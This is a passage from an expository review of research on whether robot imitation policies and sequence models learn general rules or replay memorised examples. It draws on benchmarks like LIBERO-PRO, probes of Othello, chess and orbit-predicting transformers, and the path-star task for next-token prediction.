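This works because the stored actions are relative to what the camera sees. A table that stored "go to the point 30 centimetres from the wall" would send the gripper to the same point wherever the cup was. In *RE4*, Chawla and Shome (2026) build a system that retrieves a recorded movement and adjusts it to the object's current position. If the recorded cup was 30 centimetres from the wall and the gripper stopped at 25, the system stores an offset of −5, so for a cup at 40 centimetres the gripper goes to 35. With neither this adjustment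 nor a short planned movement to the start of the retrieved one, the robot made no progress on the task shown in the paper. With both, the system did better than the learned policies the researchers compared it with. The system still looks up examples, but a rule about relative position lets it use one recording for many positions.

Looking again can also leave a robot stuck. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a diffusion policy on recordings that began with a pause of about 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. In 106 of 110 test runs, the robot never started. The policy predicted 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, which at the start of most demonstrations meant staying still throughout. The robot then saw the same scene and could make the same choice again. When Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings, only 15 of 150 runs failed to start. The policy had copied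 the pause even though it wasn't part of the operator's skill. Another policy, π0.5, predicted similarly short sequences but never froze, and Cowling has no explanation for the difference.

### Changing the scene

Larger policies are trained on far more varied data, so memorising one small set of recordings is less likely to explain their behaviour. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, where success rates above 90% are common. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score well by repeating what it learned for each scene.

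The researchers changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, while keeping every task possible. Three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, succeeded far less often when objects moved or the task changed. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0 and OpenVLA never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. When the salad dressing was removed, one model still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When alphabet soup stood there instead, the model picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove failed when told to do both in one instruction.

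If a robot reaches for an object that isn't there, that is strong evidence that it stored a movement tied to the scene. Ignoring an instruction is weaker evidence, because a policy can learn the task without the instruction if the scene already identifies it. Relying on the scene and following the instruction both fit the training recordings, as with the driver and the brake light.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the same simulated tasks. The table shows success rates for two of the ten models it tested. OpenVLA-OFT is a modified version of OpenVLA.

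| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

Changing the background lowered success much less than changing the camera's viewpoint did, so these policies weren't simply matching whole images. Several models also performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target moved. They had apparently learned to recognize the target but still depended on its usual position. The layout results combine these two changes, which partly explains why they look so much better than the results for moved objects in *LIBERO-PRO*.

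A robot policy that fails after the camera is moved wasn't necessarily replaying its demonstrations. It might compute a cup's position from where the cup appears in the image, which is a general rule as long as the camera stays put. Moving the camera breaks that rule as well as a lookup of stored examples.

### Newer models

Success rates on *LIBERO-Plus* rose quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the benchmark's changes, 2.1 points more than π0.5, the best earlier model in its comparison. Its model succeeded in 96.2% of tests with a new starting pose for the robot, but only 60.9% with a new camera viewpoint and 58.4% with a new layout. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model with nearly the opposite strengths, which reached 88.4% with new camera viewpoints but gained only 0.3 points with new starting poses. A general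 understanding of the task would presumably have improved results for both viewpoints and poses.

Some improvements have an identifiable cause. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a policy trained on one camera view succeeded in 16.8% of tests with a moved camera. Training on mixed views raised this to 74.7% but lowered success with the ordinary camera from 91.1% to 78.7%. The researchers then rendered the same moments from two viewpoints and explicitly trained the policy to choose the same actions for both. This raised success to 87.2% with a moved camera and 94.2% with the ordinary one.

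*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead has the policy express its actions as directions relative to the current scene, much as *RE4* does. The gains were largest when cameras were moved or starting poses were new. Both methods build part of the general rule into the training or the network, so their success is only partly evidence of what demonstrations teach by themselves.

*LIBERO-PRO* has remained harder. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (September 2026) introduces a model that succeeded in 98.4% of the original tasks and 96.8% of those with reworded instructions. Its success rate was 8.8% with moved objects and 5.0% with changed tasks. Only one of the six models listed exceeded 21% with either moved objects or changed tasks.

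### Swapping the demonstration

Another test for replay keeps the scene the same and changes the robot's task. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on videos of people doing tasks, paired with recordings of a robot doing the same tasks. After training, each policy receives a human video, or a written description of it, and must carry out the task in its own scene. A policy that had memorised the right movement for each scene could do the task without using the video.

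To check, the researchers used simulated tasks from the training set and swapped the video for one of another task. They left the robot's scene unchanged and counted how often the robot still completed the original task:

| Policy | Correct video | Similar task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 81% | 31% | 30% |
| Diffusion policy | 67% | 3% | 0% |

XSkill matches human and robot movements through a shared set of learned skills. Its success rate fell from 79% to 31% when given a video of a similar task instead of the original one. The success rate of π0.5, which received a written description rather than a video, fell from 73% to 15%. All four policies therefore used the demonstration. But ACT still completed the original task in nearly a third of runs with an unrelated video, so the scene alone was sometimes enough.

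The test shows that a policy uses the video to choose what to do, but not how it produces the movement, since a lookup table indexed by both video and scene would also fail when someone swapped the video. Tasks outside the training set give better evidence of that. In simulation, none of the fifteen trained versions succeeded more than 13% of the time on such tasks. On real robots, where people judged the results, the best of four policies succeeded 29% of the time.

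*The Imitator Game* also varies how far the robot's scene differs from the one in the video. The objects may be in the same places, in new places, or replaced with others of the same kind. At the hardest level, the robot has to reach the same goal with an object that works differently, for example by filling a cup from a tap when the person in the video used a teapot. After a small amount of extra training on the new tasks, the four policies on real robots succeeded in 42% of trials at the first level, 42% at the second, 39% at the third and 29% at the hardest. The drop at the hardest level suggests that they were better at adapting a movement than at finding another way to reach the goal. But they had trained on demonstrations from every level, so their similar results at the first three don't show that they could have handled moved or replaced objects without such examples.

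### More recordings and more varied ones

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues measured how performance in new settings depends on the training data. They found an approximate power law, a relation of the form

Y = βX^α

Here X is the number of training environments, objects or environment-object pairs, and Y measures how far the policy falls short in new ones. With a power law, each doubling of X multiplies Y by the same factor. If a doubling cut the shortfall from 40% to 28%, the next would cut it to about 20%. Lin and colleagues found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations when the number of environments and objects stayed fixed.

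"Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation" predicted that a policy for arranging a computer mouse would need 1,191 pairs of environment and object to score 0.99 out of 1 in unfamiliar ones. The estimate is rough because it comes from a curve fitted to only six data points. Still, a policy that improves on objects and rooms absent from its recordings has learned something that applies beyond them. Physical Intelligence also tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data. A memorised room layout would not help there, but stored grasps might.

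Cowling's October 2026 study shows how much the number of demonstrations matters in a single setting. A cheap robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling trained four policies on between 12 and 200 demonstrations and tested them on ten arrangements within the area the demonstrations covered. The figures for the diffusion policy are from the recordings without the initial pauses.

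| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, often failed to start, which explains much of its uneven record. ACT had no earlier training on robot data, while π0.5 had trained on a large collection from many robots. With the same 12 demonstrations, π0.5 got the ball between the gripper's jaws in 27 of 40 runs and ACT in 6 of 60. The earlier training evidently gave π0.5 a general ability to reach for objects, which 12 demonstrations were too few to teach. With 100 demonstrations, π0.5 no longer had this advantage over ACT.

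Most of these percentages come from 40 runs, so differences of less than about 25 points may be due to chance. Each policy trained for the same number of steps regardless of how much data it had, so a policy with 200 demonstrations trained on each recorded moment about 17 times less often than one with 12. The levelling-off at the right of the table may therefore reflect too little training.

### Telling a detailed lookup from a rule

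ACT's steep improvement looks like learning a rule, but a lookup table would improve too. If a robot replays the recording with the nearest ball position, it misses by roughly the distance between the two positions. With n recordings scattered over a fixed area, that distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Cowling measured how far the ball was from the centre of the jaws in the wrist camera's image at the first attempt to grasp it. ACT's median miss was 74 pixels with 12 demonstrations. Starting from that figure, pure replay would predict the second row of this table:

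| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured miss (pixels) | 74 | 51 | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Predicted for replay (pixels) | 74 | 51 | 36 | 26 | 18 |

The fit is rough, and pixels in a moving camera's image are a crude measure of distance. But the measurements don't rule out that ACT uses a lookup, even though it produced intermediate movements in the cup experiment.

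With enough recordings, success rates can't distinguish a robot that replays stored examples from one that has learned a general rule. Suppose a grasp works whenever the gripper arrives within 2 centimetres of the cup's centre. If the recorded positions form a square grid 2.8 centimetres apart, every cup on the grid is within 2 centimetres of a recorded position. A hundred recordings then cover a 28-centimetre square, and replay succeeds everywhere in it.

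The difference reappears when several things vary together. If the robot has to put the cup in a basket that can also be in any of 100 places, a table of complete trajectories needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 recordings. A table that looks up the reach and the placement separately needs about 200 entries, but only if its encoder ignores the basket during the reach and the cup's original position afterwards. A rule based on relative position may need far fewer recordings. An engineer could train a policy on 200 recordings with varied pairs of cup and basket positions, then test it on new pairs made from positions it had already seen. If it succeeded, it could not be replaying complete trajectories, though it could still be replaying shorter pieces.

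The engineer could detect a lookup of short recorded pieces by moving the cup a few millimetres at a time between two recorded positions and watching the planned movement. A rule would usually change the movement smoothly, while a lookup would repeat one recorded movement and then jump to another. Moving the cup beyond the recorded area is a harder test, because smooth interpolation between stored examples also fails there.

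## Whether accurate prediction recovers the process behind the data

A robot's movements can show that it is replaying recordings, but they show much less about what its network has learned. According to one argument, a learner that predicts varied behaviour well tends to contain something like the process that produced that behaviour. This is hard to test with robot demonstrations, because nobody has a full description of the operator's thinking. Researchers have therefore used data from simpler sources, such as board games and planetary orbits, to check whether networks trained to predict the data recover the process that produced it.

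### A game recorded as a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, so a reader has to reconstruct the colours of the discs to work out which moves are legal.

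In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million such lists. A program had generated the games by picking legal moves at random. The network received no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its top prediction in unseen games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

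Memorisation can't explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board from the network

As a network processes a list of moves, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a second, much smaller program that researchers train to predict a fact from those numbers, such as whether a certain square is black, white or empty. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain the information in some form.

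A powerful probe might also succeed by reconstructing the board from traces of the moves, even if the network had never done so. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the network. Their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one.

A probe can also fail when the network does represent the information. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong even on the trained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the errors to labelling discs as black or white. When they instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes got 99.6% of squares right.

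An accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), which applies probes to a robot policy, warns that a probe's success may reflect the probe more than the model. To test whether their network used the information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it.

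The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. No recording could contain such a board, so the network must have been applying something close to the rules of Othello to an internal version of the board.

From about the middle of the game, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has a shortcut for crowded boards, where most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it apparently combines several methods.

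### Chess players of different strengths

The Othello games came from a program that picked legal moves at random, so the rules and the board were almost the whole process. Games between people also depend on how the players think. Early attempts to find and edit a representation of the board in a network trained on human Othello games went poorly, perhaps because only about 130,000 games were available. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, later trained transformers to predict the next character in written records of 16 million online chess games.

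With more data, human games gave a similar result to random games. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then erased a piece from the network's activations while leaving the written record of the game unchanged. After this edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without it.

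The activations also contained an estimate of how good the players were. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the untrained network. The records didn't include ratings, but estimating a player's strength helps predict their next move. When Karvonen shifted the activations towards "low skill", the network's win rate against a weak chess program fell from 69.6% to 11.9%.

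Shifting them the other way, towards "high skill", made little difference in ordinary games, but it raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with twenty random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of such games as the work of weak players. The network had apparently been playing badly because it was predicting the moves of weak players, even though it could play better.

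The board and the players' strength are both causes of the recorded moves, so this network recovered part of the process behind its data. But neither is a method of choosing a move. One player may find a move by calculating five moves ahead, and another of equal strength may remember it from a book. A probe for the board or for strength wouldn't distinguish these two methods. Researchers can only probe for things they have already thought of, and nobody has a complete list of the ways chess players choose moves.

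### A network that predicts planets

Physics offers a case where the process is fully known. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) notes that Kepler's laws predicted positions to within a small fraction of a degree. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

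Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The formula also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that could predict as well as Kepler would also acquire Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets don't move.

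The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output forces instead of positions. They first gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers, and repeated the search on five different samples. It found a different formula each time. One was

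F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all.

This means that the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law or any other single law. It doesn't mean that the network contained a law made of cosines, because a search program will find some formula for any set of numbers. As a check, the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true masses, relative positions and velocities. For each new case, it looked up the two most similar examples and based its answer on those. The search recovered Newton's law from these answers in all five samples. A lookup was therefore enough to reproduce the law once the researchers had supplied the right variables, which the network had evidently not learned to rely on.

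Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models available in mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, but the prompt didn't say that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, even though such models train on a lot of text about physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since replaced the models.

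### The inductive bias probe

The force test is one example of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it retrains the network itself and studies how it extends a few examples to new cases. The simplest version works like this:

1. The researchers choose a description of the situation, called the state, that the network ought to be using. In Othello, this is the board.
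2. They make many small datasets. In each, every state receives a label of 0 or 1 at random, and all inputs that lead to the same state share its label.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. They compare the copies' answers on new inputs.

The labels have no meaning, so the researchers look only at which inputs the network treats alike. Suppose a counter starts on square 1 of a row and moves right (R) or left (L). The state is the square it ends on. One dataset contains two examples: RLR, which ends on square 2 and has label a, and RRRL, which ends on square 3 and has label b. A coin toss decides each label. One learner goes by the square and another by the last move, and both fit the two examples perfectly. They differ on new sequences:

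| New sequence | Ends on | Answer by square | Answer by last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | a | a |
| RRL | 2 | a | b |
| RR | 3 | b | a |

The measure of how well a learner respects state is how often it gives the same answer to inputs that share a state, here R and RRL. The learner that bases its answer on the square always does this, so it scores 1. The other does it only when a and b happen to match, so it scores 0.5.

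The measure for distinguishing state is 1 minus the rate at which answers agree for inputs in different states. Here that means comparing RR with each of the other two sequences, R and RRL. If the learner goes by the square, its answers agree only when a and b match. Random labels match half the time, so the expected score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the most a correct learner can expect. If the learner goes by the last move, its answers always agree for R and RR, and agree half the time for RRL and RR. The average agreement is 0.75, so the score is 0.25.

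Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both measures because a learner that always gave the same answer would be perfectly consistent within each state but would never distinguish one state from another. For orbits, where states and answers are continuous, they use a version based on how similar the answers are. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

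### Boards with the same legal moves

The same test on Othello seems to conflict with the earlier probes. A transformer trained on 20 million games picked legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the transformer more likely to generalize by the board.

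Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network generalizes by the set of legal moves instead. Different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the network was trained only to predict the next move. On the second measure, the transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, so it was more likely to confuse boards that shared their legal moves. They also fine-tuned a network of another type to output the whole board. Many of its boards were wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

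A transformer can reread the complete list of moves at every step, so it doesn't have to carry a full board from one move to the next. That may be why it can represent discs less accurately when they don't affect the current move.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Probes and edits show that the board is present in the activations and affects the predicted moves. The inductive bias probe shows that a network given a hundred arbitrary labels doesn't reliably use the board to label new examples. Other results from the same study suggest that move prediction taught something reusable. When researchers fine-tuned transformers to tell which colour had more discs, one already trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, while one without that training was right 75.4% of the time. The inductive bias probe also covered only ten-move openings made of the same moves in different orders, a small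 and unusual part of the game.

### Orbits with a shorter memory

The orbit network might have failed because of its design rather than because of prediction itself. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing three features of the design.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as words, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned the order of the bins. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's representation of its bin had an R² of 0.86. A network with such imprecise positions can hardly calculate distance, which the law of gravity depends on. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

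This led to compounding errors, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers then added random noise to the past positions during training, a remedy similar to noise injection for robots. With a suitable amount of noise, the network predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

Even then, the network didn't represent forces precisely until the researchers limited how many past positions it could see. Over a short time step, a planet's motion approximately obeys

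next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees only the last two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, it has to work out the acceleration. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes found these R² values:

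| Positions visible | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, came close to Kepler's description when its memory was long and to Newton's when it was short. The network with the longer memory predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have kept the one that fitted ellipses.

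The reply shows that a fairly general design choice can lead a network to represent forces, but Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Every orbit in their data also had the same central mass. If the star's mass had varied, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not have been enough to determine the strength of its pull. Because Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes, their results also don't establish that the network would generalize correctly from a handful of force labels.

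It is also somewhat unclear which process the orbit data recorded. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a body's position along an ellipse at a given time. Newton's law implies that equation for two bodies, but the program that generated the data never had to compute a force. A network that fitted ellipses would have matched the program quite closely, and nothing in its training data would have contradicted the ellipses. Three stars of similar mass don't generally follow ellipses, so recordings of such systems would better test whether prediction leads to the law of gravity.

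### Whether the test damages the network

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question the use of fine-tuning as a test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to estimate the force from its activations. Across fifty test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, the correlation fell to 0.05.

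They argue that fine-tuning erased the physics it was meant to reveal. The parts of the network that changed most lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, which may have made it easy to fit the data without using speed and distance. This objection applies better to the test on our own solar system than to the search for a force law, because Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with different stars to fine-tune for the force law.

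Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had before the test. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a simulated supernova poorly, and probes of the unchanged networks found almost no trace of its energy. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, because the network had learned the energy during the test.

However, a correlation of 0.91 does not show that the network has learned Newton's law. The probe's force estimates were off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them had an unexplained term alongside the expected 1/r². A network can also contain information about force without using it to predict. Internò and colleagues didn't test for this by editing the network's representation of force and checking whether the planet's predicted path changed, as the Othello researchers did with the board.

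Later work gives more reason to test separately whether a model uses the information that probes can read from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, constructed a case in which probes read the state of a simulated cart and pole perfectly, although the model predicted its motion incorrectly. They also tested three well-known systems that learn to predict the effects of their own actions. Some solved simple control tasks even though their predictions went wrong after a few steps, apparently because other parts of the system compensated for the errors.

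In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the binned coordinates and next-token prediction but also trained their orbit network to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the network's forecasts, even though they didn't use the extra output. Across their experiments, however, more accurate estimates of physical quantities didn't always lead to better long forecasts.

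### From planets to people

One short formula for gravity covers every orbit, and a long enough record of a planet's positions determines everything else that affects its path. A person's skill would take far longer to describe, changes with practice and tiredness, and depends on facts the recording may lack, such as the tail light that the drone never filmed. If a network can miss the law of gravity after training on 20 billion tokens, it seems unlikely to find anything as complicated as a driver's judgement. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* similarly argues that a transformer might predict the activity of nerve cells in brain recordings well without revealing what the circuit computes.

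Whether a network recovers the process behind its data may depend less on how complicated that process is than on whether something easier predicts the same data. The orbit network could predict orbits without learning the forces because a curve that is easy to fit predicts them too. In the middle of an Othello game, nothing easier seems to work as well as tracking the board, and the Othello network did track it.

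Some human behaviour can be predicted accurately without knowing its causes. For most of a drive, assuming that the driver will repeat their last action gives the right prediction, but a chess player's next move is hard to predict without the position of the pieces. One recording can contain both kinds of behaviour, so a learner trained on it may recover the causes of some actions and use shortcuts for others.

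Accurate prediction is good evidence that a network has recovered a particular part of the process only if ignoring that part would have made its predictions noticeably worse. The evidence is stronger if the data include cases where the likely shortcuts fail, such as a pedestrian who steps out in front of a moving car. If a shortcut predicts just as well, whether the network learns the shortcut or the process depends on its inductive bias.

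Much of a person's thinking has little effect on the recorded action. A chess player may examine a sacrifice for ten minutes, reject it and play the obvious move. The list of moves is the same as if the player had never considered the sacrifice, so training on that list does little to make a network reproduce the calculation.

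## Recorded answers and the thinking that led to them

Like a list of chess moves, a scientific article leaves out much of the thinking and work behind the result. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or after someone who had worked on one joined them.

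Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also didn't know everything that made their lasers work. One laser succeeded because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought unimportant. Builders could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossibly difficult, while a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

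A language model trained on finished answers also lacks a record of the work behind them. This can stop it from learning to find the answers itself, as a simple puzzle shows.

### A path with one difficult step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task, in which several arms of equal length lead outwards from one starting point. The model has to write the path from the start to the end of a particular arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

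- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives only a shuffled list of connections, such as 5–10, 2–7, 4–9, 1–3, 8–2, 4–5, 10–6, 4–8 and 9–1, and an instruction to go from 4 to 7. A person can solve the puzzle by working backwards. Only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8, so the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The model has every fact it needs, unlike in the driving example, where the drone never filmed the driver's view of a tail light. The recorded answer leaves out only the backward search.

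During training, the model predicts each number from the list of connections and the correct numbers that come before it in the answer. Only the step from 4 to 8 requires a search, because once the model has been given 8, it can find 2 by looking for the connection that begins with 8, and then find 7 the same way.

Training on this loss only weakly favours learning that search. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to each of the ten numbers has a loss of 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9, over the three steps after the start. A model that can follow connections forwards predicts the last two steps perfectly and guesses among three possible first steps, so its loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. This removes 84% of the loss without the model learning how to choose an arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding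 to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The remaining loss could still push the model towards the backward search, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it gives very little guidance. The first step is right only if every stage of the search is right. If there are four stages with ten possible operations each, only one of the 10⁴ combinations works. A combination with three correct stages does no better than one with none, so training can't improve the model gradually. This argument assumes that the model has to learn the stages separately and starts with no bias towards the right ones.

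The researchers tested three networks: a small transformer, a larger one (GPT-2) already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Each trained on up to 200,000 solved puzzles of one shape, with the numbers and the order of connections changed each time. On new puzzles of the same shape, all three did about as well as guessing, finding the right path 49% to 50% of the time with two arms, 19% to 20% with five and 8% to 10% with ten.

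When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that arm correctly to its end. They had learned to follow a path but not to choose one. Compounding error can't explain their failure to choose, because they went wrong at the first step and made few mistakes afterwards.

### The same path in a different order

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in several ways. These are GPT-2's success rates on paths of five points, including the start:

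| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, for comparison | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Predict only the first step | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Hide the earlier steps | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Write the path backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

A model that predicts only the first step gains nothing from the shortcut, yet it still fails. The shortcut therefore does harm by keeping the model from learning what it could have learned from the later steps. When the researchers hid the earlier steps, the model had to work out the whole path from the connections and the destination. It learned to predict the last steps first and then the ones before them, so each step helped it find the one before. But this method was unreliable. GPT-2 failed with it on paths of twenty points, and the networks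 without earlier training nearly always failed.

Writing the path backwards worked in far more cases, and even the small transformer and Mamba succeeded with up to ten arms. The answer 7, 2, 8, 4 contains the same numbers as 4, 8, 2, 7, but in the order the search finds them. Each number is now a simple lookup from the one before, so the recorded answer also records the reasoning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause the same problem. A novelist may decide on a character's secret before writing the betrayal it later explains. A model can predict the explanation from the earlier chapters without learning that the writer had to plan the secret first. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

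### How general the failure is

Frydenlund reproduced the failure but found that it depended on how the puzzle was presented. A small transformer succeeded in every trial when the list kept each arm's connections together and in order, and the question came before the list. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, goes further and disputes that the puzzle reveals a general weakness of next-token prediction. Randomly hiding or replacing some of the earlier steps, a common training technique, made the original version learnable. On this account, the model fails because ordinary training on the puzzle offers no smaller problems from which to build up the search, whereas hiding two steps in the middle of a path creates one. However, success fell as the arms became longer or more numerous.

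Other changes to training help too. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) describes a model that also learns the order in which later tokens will appear. The model solved five-arm puzzles perfectly, while ordinary training and two methods that predict several tokens at once did not. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect results for several diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer in any order, and about 20% for a left-to-right model. But the diffusion models' training was unstable, and runs that didn't learn the backward order early could end up guessing in forward order.

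A model can also solve the puzzle without a backward search if it has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one very large graph instead of a new one for each question. They trained networks on the graph's individual connections, in both directions, and on the correct first step for three quarters of the arms. The networks could then choose the first step for the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs with as many as 50,000 points.

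The networks could do this because they had learned similar internal representations for points on the same arm. To choose the right first step, a network only has to find the neighbour of the start whose representation is most similar to the destination's, rather than trace the path backwards. A simple table of connections would have fitted the data equally well, and in small tests the networks learned such a table first. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the later arrangement of representations to an inductive bias in a simpler kind of network, but they don't yet have a full explanation for transformers.

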